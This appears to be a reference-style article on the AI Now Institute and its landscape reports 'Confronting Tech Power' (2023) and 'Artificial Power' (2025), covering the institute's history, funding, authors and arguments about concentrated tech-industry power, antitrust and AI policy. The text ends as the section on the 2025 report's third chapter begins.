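# The AI Now Institute's landscape reports: Confronting Tech Power (2023) and Artificial Power (2025)

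## The AI Now Institute and the authors of the two reports

The AI Now Institute is a policy research organisation in New York that studies the social consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) and of the industry that builds it. Its two directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, published *AI Now 2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power* in April 2023 and, with their colleague Kate Brennan, *Artificial Power* in June 2025. In both reports the authors treat the power that AI gives to a few large companies as the main problem with the technology, more serious than any particular fault in the software. The institute came to that view gradually, after early work that dealt mostly with biased and opaque software in public services.

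### Origins at New York University

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the institute at New York University (NYU), which celebrated the launch on 15 November 2017. Crawford was then a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Whittaker led Google's Open Research Group, which she had founded. Six of the university's schools backed the institute, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, and the American Civil Liberties Union joined as a partner. At the time, Crawford spoke of both AI's "extraordinary potential upsides" and its risks in courts, schools and insurance.

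The AI Now Institute (2017) announced its second annual report in October 2017, a month before the institute itself launched. The report made ten recommendations and had chapters on labour and automation, bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, and ethics and governance. The boldest recommendation was that public bodies in criminal justice, health care, welfare and education should immediately stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. The announcement cited ProPublica journalists, who had shown that software used to predict reoffending was biased against African Americans, and a study at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, which had found that a system for sorting pneumonia patients missed a major risk factor for severe complications. As a remedy, the institute proposed validation, auditing or public review.

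By 2023 Kak and Myers West had lost faith in part of that remedy. They wrote that third-party audits let companies hand outsiders the job of finding and fixing harm. They drew a more hopeful lesson from facial recognition. The technology seemed to be spreading unchecked when the institute wrote its 2018 report, but local campaigners then pressured a number of cities into banning it.

### Advising the Federal Trade Commission

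Between the early reports and the 2023 one, three senior people from the institute at NYU worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. On 19 November 2021 the FTC announced that its chair, Lina Khan, had appointed Whittaker, Kak and Myers West as senior advisors on AI. Together with Olivier Sylvain, a law professor, they formed "an informal AI Strategy Group" that worked with the agency's technologists and policy staff. In the same announcement Khan named an economist, John Kwoka, to help revise the agency's approach to mergers. She said all the appointments were needed to keep pace with "new market realities".

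Kak and Myers West say little in the 2023 report about what they did at the agency, and the lessons they take from it are general. OpenAI released ChatGPT during their last month there, at the end of 2022. The excitement that followed persuaded them that regulators should treat AI as something companies already use on people, and leave aside what they call a "philosophical futurist exercise". They also concluded that governments need not write policy from scratch, because AI companies already have to obey existing law and any new rules can build on it. They had good reason to think so, having just left an agency with broad powers over unfair business practices, but the report describes no case in which the approach worked.

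### Independence and money

The institute left the university while its future directors were at the FTC. On its own website the AI Now Institute describes itself as independent "as of mid-2022". Older descriptions have lingered. InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*, a profile on a conservative website that tracks advocacy groups, relies on pages its writers consulted in June 2024 and still places the institute at NYU. (It also gives the founding year as 2007.)

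For some years after becoming independent, AI Now operated through a fiscal sponsor rather than as a charity in its own right. A fiscal sponsor is an established non-profit that receives grants on behalf of a project and handles its accounts. AI Now's sponsor was Aspiration, which supports technology work by non-profit groups, and the institute still named it in that role in autumn 2025. Both landscape reports therefore date from the period of sponsorship. By November 2026 the institute was describing itself as a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities, and had acquired a board of directors. The board members, whom it called "longstanding advisors and supporters", were the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, the journalist Karen Hao and the law professor Veena Dubal. Dubal had commented on parts of the 2023 report before publication.

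The institute's stated policy is to take no money from corporate donors, including technology companies. It says that its funding comes from foundations, that grants are generally not tied to specific projects, and that funders have no say over its findings. Its website shows the logos of current supporters but not the amounts they gave, so the figures have to come from the foundations. The Ford Foundation gave $170,000 through Aspiration for the year from March 2022, for research on "the ethical use and regulation of artificial intelligence technologies". A second Ford Foundation grant, of $575,000, ran from February 2023 to March 2025, a period that included the publication of *Confronting Tech Power*. In line with the institute's own change of subject, this grant's stated purpose was research on the harms of "unaccountable and concentrated power within the tech industry".

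More recent grants are larger or more specific. In February 2026 the MacArthur Foundation, which had also supported the 2017 report, announced $2 million to expand the institute's work on national security and AI. A few months later Humanity AI, a fund pooled by ten foundations, granted the institute $500,000 for policy research on AI's effects on labour, climate and government, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Neither grant pays for a single named report, but both are for specific subjects, which is slightly at odds with the institute's general statement that its money is not earmarked.

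InfluenceWatch, citing the institute's own website as of June 2024, lists Microsoft Research and the AI company DeepMind among AI Now's past funders. It lists the funders at that date as the Open Society Foundations, Ford, the Mozilla Foundation, the Omidyar Network and Luminate. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, created the last two. The Daily Wire, a conservative news outlet, argued in June 2024 that organisations with Omidyar's backing, including AI Now, had used their influence to place people in the Biden administration's regulatory agencies. The funding and the FTC appointments are public knowledge, but they do not show that a funder arranged the appointments.

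### The authors

Amba Kak is a lawyer who trained in India and at Oxford. She advised India's telecommunications regulator on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, and then worked on policy at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, before joining AI Now. As of 2026 she is its co-executive director. According to her AI Now biography, she also sits on the board of the Signal Foundation, the non-profit behind the Signal messaging app, and served on Zohran Mamdani's transition team when he was New York's mayor-elect. According to a 2024 profile in TIME, in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was breaking records for growth, she doubted that AI would upset the order of Silicon Valley and expected it to strengthen the firms already on top. In the 2023 report she and Myers West call those firms Big Tech, by which they chiefly mean Google, Apple, Facebook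 (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft.

Sarah Myers West, the other co-executive director, is a social scientist with a doctorate from the University of Southern California, where she studied the political economy of the technology industry. According to the AI Now Institute, her forthcoming book, *Tracing Code*, is about the origins of commercial surveillance. Her recent work has moved towards finance. In *AI and the American Dream*, her written testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Myers West (2026) warned about the debt used to finance new data centres and urged Congress to act before an economic crisis.

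Kate Brennan joined them as an author for the 2025 report. She is also a lawyer, with a degree from Yale, but worked in the tech industry before law. She ran digital marketing for progressive non-profits and unions, and later worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit, marketing products meant to counter disinformation, censorship and online harassment. She was associate director of the AI Now Institute in autumn 2025, and the institute lists her as senior director in 2026.

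Whittaker is now president of Signal and remains the institute's chief advisor. She is not an author of the 2023 report, but Kak and Myers West credit her and three others with "research and editorial contributions". Crawford has no such credit, and by June 2024 she was no longer active at the institute.

### Terms that the reports take for granted

The authors borrow much of their vocabulary from antitrust and privacy law, and they use it mostly without explanation.

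*Compute* is the usual shorthand for the chips, data centres and cloud services needed to train and run AI models. Training a large model can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for months, and answering each user's question afterwards takes a little more computing. Few companies own equipment on this scale. The others rent it from a cloud provider, above all Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Even OpenAI rents, and in her Senate testimony Myers West lists its deals for computing infrastructure, worth $300 billion with the software company Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $38 billion with Amazon. A start-up that rents from Microsoft while selling a product that competes with Microsoft's own is in an awkward position, because it pays a rival and depends on it for computing power.

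A *data advantage* is the lead a company gains by having more information about people's behaviour than its competitors. The owner of a popular search engine sees which results people click on and which they ignore, and can use this to improve the product. The better product attracts more users, who generate more data. A newcomer with equally good engineers has no such record to learn from. Myers West says on a Ford Foundation page that building AI takes massive amounts of data and the computing power to process it, and that very few companies control either.

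One way to limit the data advantage is *data minimization*, which means legally restricting what data a company may collect, produce or keep. Such a rule would bar a torch app from recording where its users go, because the app doesn't need their location to work. The European Union's data protection law already includes this principle. The limit on producing data matters for AI because software can infer things that nobody disclosed, such as a pregnancy from a shopping list.

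A *bright-line rule* is a prohibition or limit that applies without case-by-case balancing. A speed limit is a bright-line rule, unlike a duty to drive with reasonable care. Kak and Myers West use the example of city bans on facial recognition. An official enforcing a ban only has to show that someone used the system, and a company gains nothing by arguing that its version is unusually accurate. But a flat ban also stops uses that most people would welcome, such as searching for a missing child.

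In antitrust law, a *structural remedy* changes what a company owns, while a behavioural remedy changes only how it acts. The classic American case is the telephone company AT&T, which gave up its local networks in 1984 under a settlement with the government. A judge could instead have left the company whole and ordered it to connect its rivals' calls on fair terms, but someone would then have had to monitor its compliance for years. The equivalent in AI would be making a cloud provider sell the part of its business that develops models.

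Whether a court will order anything so drastic depends partly on how it defines harm. Since the 1980s, American courts have mostly applied the *consumer welfare standard*, under which they judge mergers and business conduct mainly by their effect on consumers, especially on the prices they pay. That test is hard to apply to free products. If the owner of a free app buys a small competitor, for example, the price stays at zero. Khan became known for this criticism through her 2017 law review article *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*, years before she ran the FTC. Defenders of the standard answer that it also covers quality and innovation, and that it gives judges a firmer basis for decisions than a general unease about company size.

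Kak and Myers West object to the political power of large technology firms as well as their economic power, so prices are only part of their concern. They write that these firms use lobbying to protect their position, and they cite a 2014 article by Khan and the law professor Zephyr Teachout on how market structure becomes political influence.

### What a landscape report is

In a landscape report, the authors synthesize existing research, journalism and law, argue for an interpretation of this material, and recommend what should happen next. They do not run their own experiments or surveys. In the 2023 report, Kak and Myers West write that the problems with AI are already well documented and that it is time to move from diagnosing harms to remedying them. On the report's web page, they describe it as "strategic guidance" that takes "a bird's eye view" of the available levers. They also identify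 popular policies that they think reformers should abandon. They focus mainly on the United States, and discuss the European Union and other places when policy there has effects elsewhere.

A sentence near the start of the 2023 report illustrates its method. *Confronting Tech Power* states that AI worsens inequality in housing, credit, health care and education, with a footnote for each. The housing note cites an economics article on discrimination by online lenders, and the credit note cites a witness's testimony to a congressional task force. The health care note cites a well-known study in *Science* of bias in an algorithm used to manage patients' health, and the education note cites an article in the online magazine *Slate*. These sources are quite different in strength, but the sentence gives them equal weight, so readers have to check the notes to judge how solid each claim is.

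Some of the notes cite the institute or people connected to it. On the opening pages, the authors cite AI Now's 2018 report, a review of 2019 that Whittaker co-wrote, and a talk by Whittaker in support of the suggestion that "artificial intelligence" is best seen as a marketing term. They also thank eighteen outside readers for comments on parts of the report, including the antitrust scholar Maurice Stucke and the trade campaigner Lori Wallach. Several of these readers work on the same causes as the institute, and they commented as colleagues, without a journal referee's power to reject a paper.

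## Confronting Tech Power, April 2023

Confronting Tech Power makes its central claim in a heading of its executive summary, "There is no AI without Big Tech." Kak and Myers West argue that nobody can build a model like the one behind ChatGPT without the data and computing power of a handful of firms. Those firms also have a political advantage, because governments increasingly treat them as national assets and hesitate to restrain them. If Kak and Myers West are right, a regulator who makes an AI product more accurate or less biased does not reduce its owner's power.

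### Computing power and the cost of large models

Kak and Myers West call AI start-ups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". Start-ups rent their servers from the large firms and usually compete with each other to be bought by one of them. They can rarely own the equipment themselves. The AI Now Institute's online version of the executive summary lists the obstacles as the cost, the supply of chips, the location of data centres and the small number of engineers who can use such equipment efficiently. These obstacles favour operators that are already large. Even Microsoft was short of capacity in early 2023. The news site The Information reported that it rationed hardware among its AI teams to keep enough for the language model GPT-4.

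*Confronting Tech Power* also says that the large firms are already using their control of resources against competitors. It cites a March 2023 Bloomberg story reporting that Microsoft had threatened to cut off customers who used data from its Bing search engine to build rival AI search products. The example fits awkwardly in a passage about computing power, since the resource was data.

Two cost figures support the argument, and both are rough. Kak and Myers West write that "some estimates" put the cost of running ChatGPT at $3 million a month. The source is a tweet by the computer scientist Tom Goldstein, who estimated $100,000 a day on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch. He called this a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and noted that he had assumed the machines were always busy and handled one request at a time, whereas OpenAI probably grouped requests when demand was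 high and left chips idle when it was low. Kak and Myers West quote these caveats only in a footnote. The same footnote cites an article headlined with the question of whether ChatGPT costs $3 million a *day*, thirty times as much.

The other figure is $20 million in computing costs to train PaLM, a language model that Google announced in April 2022. It comes from an estimate that the researcher Lennart Heim published on his blog that month. A well-funded start-up could have paid either sum, so the figures alone do not show that only a few companies could compete. Confronting Tech Power also argues that even if costs fall, the large firms will keep the advantage of having started first, with models they have had time to refine and staff who know how to build them. The report counts OpenAI on Microsoft's side because Microsoft had invested in it. Otherwise, the best-known AI product of 2023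 would seem to have come from outside the large firms.

### Open access and open source

Companies often respond that AI is open to everyone. In September 2022 ten industry associations, led by the software trade group BSA, opposed any legal liability for developers of general-purpose AI models. They said liability would damage open-source development in Europe, and gave the example of a lone programmer who publishes a document-reading tool and is then held liable for uses that nobody could foresee.

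In the report's chapter on large models, the AI Now Institute calls such examples a caricature and accuses the industry of confusing two meanings of "open". "Open source" refers to particular licences and permissions for reusing software. Companies such as OpenAI offered something closer to "open access". Customers could send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel between two programs, but could not see the model or its training data. In its paper on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size and architecture, the computing power behind it and how it had assembled the training data, citing competition and safety.

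Some projects publish their code, but Kak and Myers West argue that these will probably still depend on the large firms for computing power. A footnote compares this with mobile phones, where the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Google's relatively open approach to Android had strengthened its hold on the market much as Apple's closed approach had done for Apple. The argument is stronger for training a model than for using one, because once somebody has paid for the training and released the model, others can run or adapt it with far less equipment. Kak and Myers West do not discuss how much independence this would give those users.

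### The data advantage: DoubleClick and Onavo

Kak and Myers West expect the firms with the most data about people's behaviour to make the best consumer AI products. They focus on how those firms got the data, often by buying other companies.

In April 2007 Google announced it would buy DoubleClick for $3.1 billion. DoubleClick made the leading software for placing ads on publishers' web pages, and Google's own version had failed to catch on. Google stressed at the time that its privacy policies prevented it from combining its own data on users with data from other websites. The law professor Peter Swire told the FTC that it should consider privacy anyway, because weaker privacy protection makes a service worse, and merger law already takes quality into account. The FTC let the deal go ahead without acting on his argument, and the European Commission also treated data protection as a separate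 matter.

In 2016 Google quietly reversed its policy. It could now join all its data on a person under a single identifier and offer advertisers much more precise targeting. It also masked those identifiers from publishers, which made it harder for them to track their own readers. Kak and Myers West point out that by 2016 Google had less reason to fear that annoyed users would leave for a competitor. Much of their account of these effects comes from the complaint that the US Justice Department and several states filed against Google in January 2023, so it is partly one side's case in a lawsuit. But the original approval was clearly weak even without the complaint's evidence, because the limit on combining data was Google's own policy, which Google could change.

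In 2013 Facebook paid $120 million for Onavo, whose virtual private network (VPN) app routed all of a phone's internet traffic through Onavo's servers. This let Facebook see which other apps Onavo's users opened. Internal documents released by a UK parliamentary committee in 2018 show that Facebook used this data to track the reach of rival services. In 2014 it bought one of them, WhatsApp, for $19 billion. Kak and Myers West, citing a book by the antitrust scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, say that the Onavo data played a significant part in that decision. Facebook later paid people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install a rebranded version of the app, until Apple blocked the app for breaking its rules.

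The report lists ten such "data mergers" between 2007 and 2022, eight of them completed. One exception was Facebook's purchase of Giphy, a library of animated images. The CMA ordered Facebook's parent company, Meta, to sell Giphy, partly because Meta could have made TikTok, Twitter and Snapchat hand over more user data in return for access to its images.

### How a privacy rule can help the largest firms

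Kak and Myers West think some privacy reforms increase the data advantage. A third-party cookie lets an advertising company recognise the same person on many unrelated websites, while first-party data is what a company collects on its own services. If a law stops third-party tracking, an independent advertising firm may lose most of its information. Google loses that source too, but it still collects data from its search engine, video site, maps and phone software. Its lead over competitors could therefore grow even though it has less data than before.

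*Confronting Tech Power* uses Privacy Sandbox, Google's plan to move away from third-party cookies, as its test case. Publishers complained that the plan would cut their advertising income and strengthen Google, and the CMA opened an investigation in January 2021. It told Google that the proposals would probably amount to an abuse of a dominant position. Google then offered commitments, including internal barriers meant to prevent it from having better access to data than other companies, and the CMA agreed to end the investigation. Kak and Myers West doubt that a regulator can verify what happens inside Google's systems, and they dislike an arrangement that requires it to do so.

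The usual remedy in competition law would be to make Google share its data. Publishers would gain, but more companies would hold more personal information. Kak and Myers West follow Stucke, who argues that companies funded by targeted advertising compete to exploit their users, so more competition of this kind is no improvement. Confronting Tech Power would instead restrict all companies' collection of data for advertising, whether first-party or third-party. This removes the conflict between privacy and competition, but many of the publishers who complained about Google also depend on targeted advertising, and the report does not estimate what the restriction would cost them.

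### Geopolitical standing

The geopolitical advantage is harder to measure than data or chips because it is mostly an argument that officials have come to accept. Kak and Myers West write that talk of an AI race with China has gone from an occasional talking point to an institutional position that the government should support AI companies and never restrain them. This position equates the success of a few firms with the economic strength of the United States.

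In 2021 twelve former national security officials used this argument against new antitrust laws, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to large technology companies. Those ties are a reason for suspicion but do not show that the warning was wrong. *Confronting Tech Power* answers the argument itself by turning to industrial policy. It quotes President Biden's order on competition, according to which the answer to foreign monopolies "is not the tolerance of domestic monopolization". It also cites Tim Wu, a former adviser to Biden, who thinks that governments should invest in basic technology and in whole ecosystems rather than in favoured companies. The report gives Europe little credit for its tougher record, noting that Europe has few technology giants of its own to protect, so prosecuting American ones also suits its economic interest.

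### The case against relying on audits

By early 2023, lawmakers in Europe and the United States were proposing algorithmic audits as a remedy for harmful AI. In a first-party audit, a company inspects its own system. In a second-party audit, it pays a contractor such as Deloitte or PwC to inspect it. Journalists and independent researchers carry out third-party audits, with no contract and often no help from the company.

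Kak and Myers West object to making any of these the main policy response. A law that requires an audit makes a company inspect, document and report, but doesn't prohibit anything. They argue, for example, that telling workers their employer used an algorithm to push down their wages is no substitute for requiring fair wages. Companies can absorb such procedures as a cost of doing business, which they think is why so many companies approve of them. When Washington state regulated facial recognition, Microsoft supported a law with audits and consultation, while many campaigners wanted to ban police use altogether.

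Auditors also lack agreed standards of harm. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires the largest ones to look for "systemic risks" to fundamental rights, which leaves auditors to decide what counts. Deloitte proposed to use its own methods. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never agree to audit Facebook, because the possible harms were too varied for any template. The hiring software company HireVue commissioned an independent audit and publicised the results as evidence that its software was unbiased, although the audit had not covered the facial analysis and performance predictions that critics had objected to. Kak and Myers West have more confidence in inspections by regulators who are looking for a specific breach of the law, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the hotel website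 Trivago.

*Confronting Tech Power* itself contains the best evidence for the other side. It says third-party audits have been "pivotal in galvanizing advocacy" and names *Gender Shades*, a 2018 MIT Media Lab project that found commercial face-analysis software was least accurate on darker-skinned women. The following year, San Francisco banned its city agencies from using facial recognition. Outside researchers helped build the case for such bans, which are the report's leading example of a policy that works.

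The two positions are compatible if audits supply evidence that leads to prohibitions. Kak and Myers West agree that having both would be ideal, but they argue that audits are crowding out prohibitions. They list many audit proposals and companies that support them, which shows that audits were popular but not that legislators would otherwise have passed bans. Their preferred alternative, requiring companies to prove a product safe before release as drug makers do, shares part of the problem with audits, because somebody would have to check the proof and would need a standard of harm to check it against.

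### Priorities and competition policy

The recommendations follow four strategic priorities. Companies should have to show that they are not doing harm, so that the public does not have to find out afterwards. Campaigners should connect areas of policy that are usually handled separately, as Italy's privacy regulator had just done by using data protection law to ban ChatGPT. They should recognise when an industry has adopted a reform in order to weaken it, and change their strategy. They should also look beyond legislation to workers' organising and shareholder pressure. In 2021, for example, Microsoft agreed to an independent assessment of its human rights impact after shareholders filed a proposal.

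On competition, Kak and Myers West want Congress to pass the whole package of antitrust bills from 2021 and 2022. It includes:

- the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would stop large platforms from favouring their own products, for instance in Amazon's search results;
- the Open App Markets Act, which would make Apple and Google allow apps from outside their own stores;
- the Platform Competition and Opportunity Act, which would presume that a dominant platform's purchase of a competitor is illegal unless the platform can show otherwise;
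- the ACCESS Act, which would make it easier for users to take their data to another service;
- the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, a structural remedy that would bar platforms from owning businesses that create a conflict of interest.

Two modest bills from the package, on merger filing fees and on where states can bring antitrust cases, had already become law. *Confronting Tech Power* describes the package as still before Congress, but the remaining bills had lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023, so supporters would have had to reintroduce them. The report also calls on the FTC and the Justice Department, which were revising their merger guidelines, to examine whether a deal would concentrate data and to intervene before the harm occurs.

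Confronting Tech Power treats data minimization as a way to promote both privacy and competition. Kak and Myers West find the European version, in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), too vague and too weakly enforced. A company can claim that it needs almost unlimited data to maximise its advertising revenue. They prefer bright-line rules, such as a ban on using personal data for targeted advertising or on collecting biometric data in schools. Biometric data are measurements of a person's body, such as the face or voice. They want the legal definition to include systems that guess at mood or attention without identifying anyone. Carmakers were already installing camera systems of this kind to monitor drivers.

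### General-purpose models and the EU AI Act

In April 2023 the EU was negotiating its AI Act, which would place the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring. A general-purpose model has no single use, so negotiators disagreed about whether its developer should have any duties. According to Kak and Myers West, the European Commission's original proposal effectively exempted these developers. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted some requirements but left the details for later.

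Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued for regulating the companies that use a model. He wrote that good design cannot guarantee that a model will be safe and fair in every application, or settle whether a particular application should exist. A bank that uses a language model to judge loan applicants knows what is at stake and can test for it, whereas the model's developer may not know that the bank is using it this way.

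Kak and Myers West reply that many harms, including bias, begin with the developer's choice of training data and design, which the bank cannot see or change. They also argue that developers earn money by licensing their models, so it would be unfair to let them pass all the liability to their customers. Like the Mozilla Foundation, they favour shared responsibility, with different duties at each stage.

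This answers the proposal to regulate only downstream users, but Engler's main point still holds, because even a careful developer cannot make every later use acceptable. Developers can meet some duties without knowing how customers will use the model, such as documenting the training data, which *Confronting Tech Power* recommends making compulsory. The report's chapter on audits criticises procedural requirements of this kind, although here the report recommends one alongside enforcement of existing law. The FTC had recently explained that its powers already covered generative AI that companies used for fraud or advertised with false claims.

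### Workers, finance, climate and trade

Kak and Myers West propose some of their firmest limits for the workplace. They say employers should not monitor toilets, workers' own cars or time off duty, and should not sell workers' data. They would ban emotion recognition at work, meaning software sold as able to read feelings from faces or voices, and algorithms that use data about workers to pay them differently. They reject consent as a safeguard because a worker who refuses may lose the job. They also distrust rules that require a human to approve automated decisions, since people tend to defer to the software and may then be blamed for its mistakes. They overstate their case when they write that workplace surveillance has "little to do with productivity, efficiency, or safety". Some of it plainly serves those purposes, and the case for limits does not depend on denying that.

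A short chapter on finance is mainly about how technology firms spend their capital on influence, through lobbying, research funding and the recruitment of officials. The report's lobbying figures need some care. *Confronting Tech Power* states in its antitrust chapter that lobbying *increased* by almost $95 million between 2021 and 2022, but the Bloomberg headline it cites refers to a "$95 Million Spending Spree". The report ends with a short chapter on the climate costs of Big Tech. The chapter on large models also touches on these costs, summarising *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues that warned of the energy needed to train such models.

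The least familiar recommendation concerns trade agreements, which can limit what a government may regulate at home. Some guarantee the secrecy of source code, and the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement of 2019 extends this to detailed descriptions of algorithms, which a transparency law might require a company to disclose. Clauses against discrimination are a problem for competition law because a rule for very large platforms mostly affects American companies, so the United States could attack it as discriminatory even though it mentions no nationality. Kak and Myers West wanted negotiators to keep such clauses out of the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, which the United States was then discussing with 13 other countries. Congress had not yet passed a general law on data privacy or algorithmic accountability, and a trade agreement could have restricted such a law in advance.

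## Artificial Power, June 2025

Congress had still passed no general law on privacy or AI when Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) returned to the subject in *Artificial Power*. They keep the 2023 claim that AI concentrates power in a few firms, and add that AI "is predominantly used on us, not by us". They have in mind people such as a tenant whom a landlord rejects because screening software got her record wrong, or an asylum seeker whose application a government program marks as fraudulent. Unlike someone who opens a chatbot, neither chose the software, and they may never learn that anyone used it. The software's accuracy is secondary in this argument, because accurate software would also strengthen the landlord or the agency.

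The title has two meanings. Technology companies have gained real power through AI, both as a set of automation tools and as a marketing term. That power is also artificial, because it is inflated and depends on investors, subsidies and a widespread belief that nobody can change the industry's course. Brennan and colleagues therefore think it can be disrupted.

### Four narratives

The first chapter is about ideas that make the industry's growth seem inevitable. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Brennan and colleagues call it "the argument to end all arguments", because almost any present harm looks small beside a technology that will supposedly solve everything. Their example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate harm of data centres by arguing that people are bad at coordinating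 and AGI has a better chance of solving the problem. They also point out that definitions of AGI vary widely. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

As evidence that AGI is not close, Brennan and colleagues cite an Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That forecast dates from early 2025 and covers only one route to AGI, and models have improved a great deal since. The rest of their case is about who gains from the belief that AGI is close, but a prediction can help a company raise money and still be right. They are also suspicious of people who warn that AI could destroy humanity, since such warnings make the products sound all-powerful.

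The chapter next criticises the idea that AI companies are too big to fail. Seven technology firms made up more than 30 percent of the value of the S&P 500 share index, so a collapse in AI would hurt many people who never chose to invest in it. This gives governments a reason to keep the boom going. The Department of Energy had identified sixteen federal sites for rapid data centre construction, and in April 2025 President Trump signed an order to expand coal mining that cited demand from data centres. Brennan and colleagues compare this support to the bailouts of banks and carmakers, but consider AI a more speculative business with no proven value to the public.

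*Artificial Power* then returns to the race with China, which the 2023 report had treated mainly as an excuse for not regulating. By 2025 the race was also being used to justify subsidies, direct investment and export controls. The report traces much of this to the Biden administration and says that Trump removed the conditions Biden had attached. Companies changed course too. In February 2025, for instance, Google dropped its long-standing ban on the use of its AI for weapons. But the race no longer benefits the whole industry. Export controls shut the chipmaker Nvidia out of a large market, and Nvidia has responded by promoting "sovereign AI", the idea that each country should build its own systems, which would require a lot of chips.

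The last narrative is that regulation hinders innovation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was "essential", and within fifteen months he was lobbying against what Brennan and colleagues call a minor safety provision. In California the industry fought SB 1047, a bill that would have required documentation and review from the largest developers of advanced models. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Brennan and colleagues reply that stable rules and fair competition help innovation, but they give this only a paragraph and no example. They come closest in their executive summary, where they mention that the chip designer Arm did well on the stock market after its sale to Nvidia fell through, but Arm is only one company and nobody knows how it would have done under Nvidia.

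### How the largest firms win

In the second chapter, "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose", Brennan and colleagues explain why they expect the largest technology firms to profit however AI develops. They start with cloud computing. OpenAI no longer has to buy all its computing power from Microsoft, but it still spends more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's services and owes the company 20 percent of its revenue. CoreWeave, a new cloud provider that presents itself as an alternative to the largest firms, is heavily in debt and gets most of its business from firms like Microsoft.

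The Chinese start-up DeepSeek seemed to threaten this arrangement in January 2025, when it released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the computing cost. Brennan and colleagues respond with the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption because people find more uses for it once it is cheap. If compute stays scarce, cloud providers control the supply, and if it becomes cheap, they sell more of it. Because this argument fits either outcome, it needs independent support. Artificial Power cites the stock market, where Amazon, Meta and Apple rose on the day that the DeepSeek news cut Nvidia's share price by almost 17 percent. It does not mention how Microsoft and Google, the two big cloud providers besides Amazon, did that day.

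Control of distribution matters more if models become interchangeable, because customers will then tend to use whichever one comes with the products they already have. Google has built its Gemini model into search, and Microsoft sells its Copilot assistant with its office software. A state agency that hires the consultancy Deloitte may also end up with Gemini, since Deloitte has a partnership with Google's cloud business. When the Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. Artificial Power takes this as a sign that start-ups lack their own route to users. ChatGPT is a counterexample, since OpenAI found a huge audience for it without owning a browser, a phone or an office suite.

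The third advantage is the data centres. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon expected to spend about $300 billion on them in 2025. If demand for AI collapsed, these companies could use many of the buildings for ordinary cloud storage and let leases on others lapse, as Microsoft had begun to do. Electricity companies would find it harder to withdraw, because they are building power plants and lines for customers whose minimum contracts last two years on average. If those customers leave, households may have to cover the cost.

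State governments also carry some of the risk. Indiana exempts data centres from sales tax on electricity for up to fifty years. For a single 1,000-megawatt centre, the lost revenue adds up to more than $1.7 billion. Brennan and colleagues also blame data centres for a 37 percent rise in Georgia household bills in under two years, but this claim is less reliable because Georgia Power's customers were also paying for two new nuclear reactors at the time. They are more careful about forecasts of future demand, noting that developers often ask several utilities to supply the same project, so the forecasts may count it more than once.

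### The bubble and the house

Brennan and colleagues write of the industry's finances that "this is a bubble." They report that OpenAI lost $5 billion but had a valuation of $300 billion, and that Anthropic burned through $5.6 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion. They add that no profitable uses of AI exist "or are even on the horizon".

Notes to the AI Now Institute's online version of the summary give the sources for the loss figures. The OpenAI figure comes from an article about financial projections that The Information published in October 2024, before the year was over. The Anthropic figure comes from a newsletter by Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the industry. Brennan and colleagues say that Anthropic spent the money "this year", but the newsletter is dated 24 February 2025, so the figure must refer mainly to 2024.

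A business can make large losses now and still make money later, so much of the argument depends on the statement about profitable uses. Artificial Power weakens that statement in its second chapter, which calls demand for cloud services "the quickest path to AI profit" and says that Meta can use AI to make more effective advertisements at little extra cost. (A note in the AI Now Institute's online version gives Meta's forecast of its 2035 revenue from generative AI as up to $4.1 trillion, but the headline it cites gives $1.4 trillion.) The statement is easier to defend if it applies only to companies whose main business is developing models.

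*Artificial Power* argues that AI can be a bubble and still entrench the companies inflating it, because "the house always wins". The two claims are consistent because they are mostly about different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on future profits from AI to justify their valuations. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have other income and collect rent from the developers in the meantime, so they can survive a crash while utilities, taxpayers and smaller firms absorb much of the damage.

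*Artificial Power*'s claim that the house always wins is less certain. Brennan and colleagues concede that buildings designed for AI chips are harder to reuse than ordinary data centres, and that without public money the large firms could lose billions on them. Their historical example also weakens the claim. After the dot-com crash of 2000, private equity firms bought underused data centres and sold them at a profit when cloud computing took off, so the gains went to these later buyers and not to the companies they had bought from. If the claim is right, a crash alone will not disrupt the large firms' power, and somebody would have to use the opportunity politically.

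### MyCity, DOGE and the use of cases

In the third chapter, Brennan and colleagues argue that "AI consistently fails the public", using cases from schools, hospitals, farms, welfare offices and immigration enforcement.

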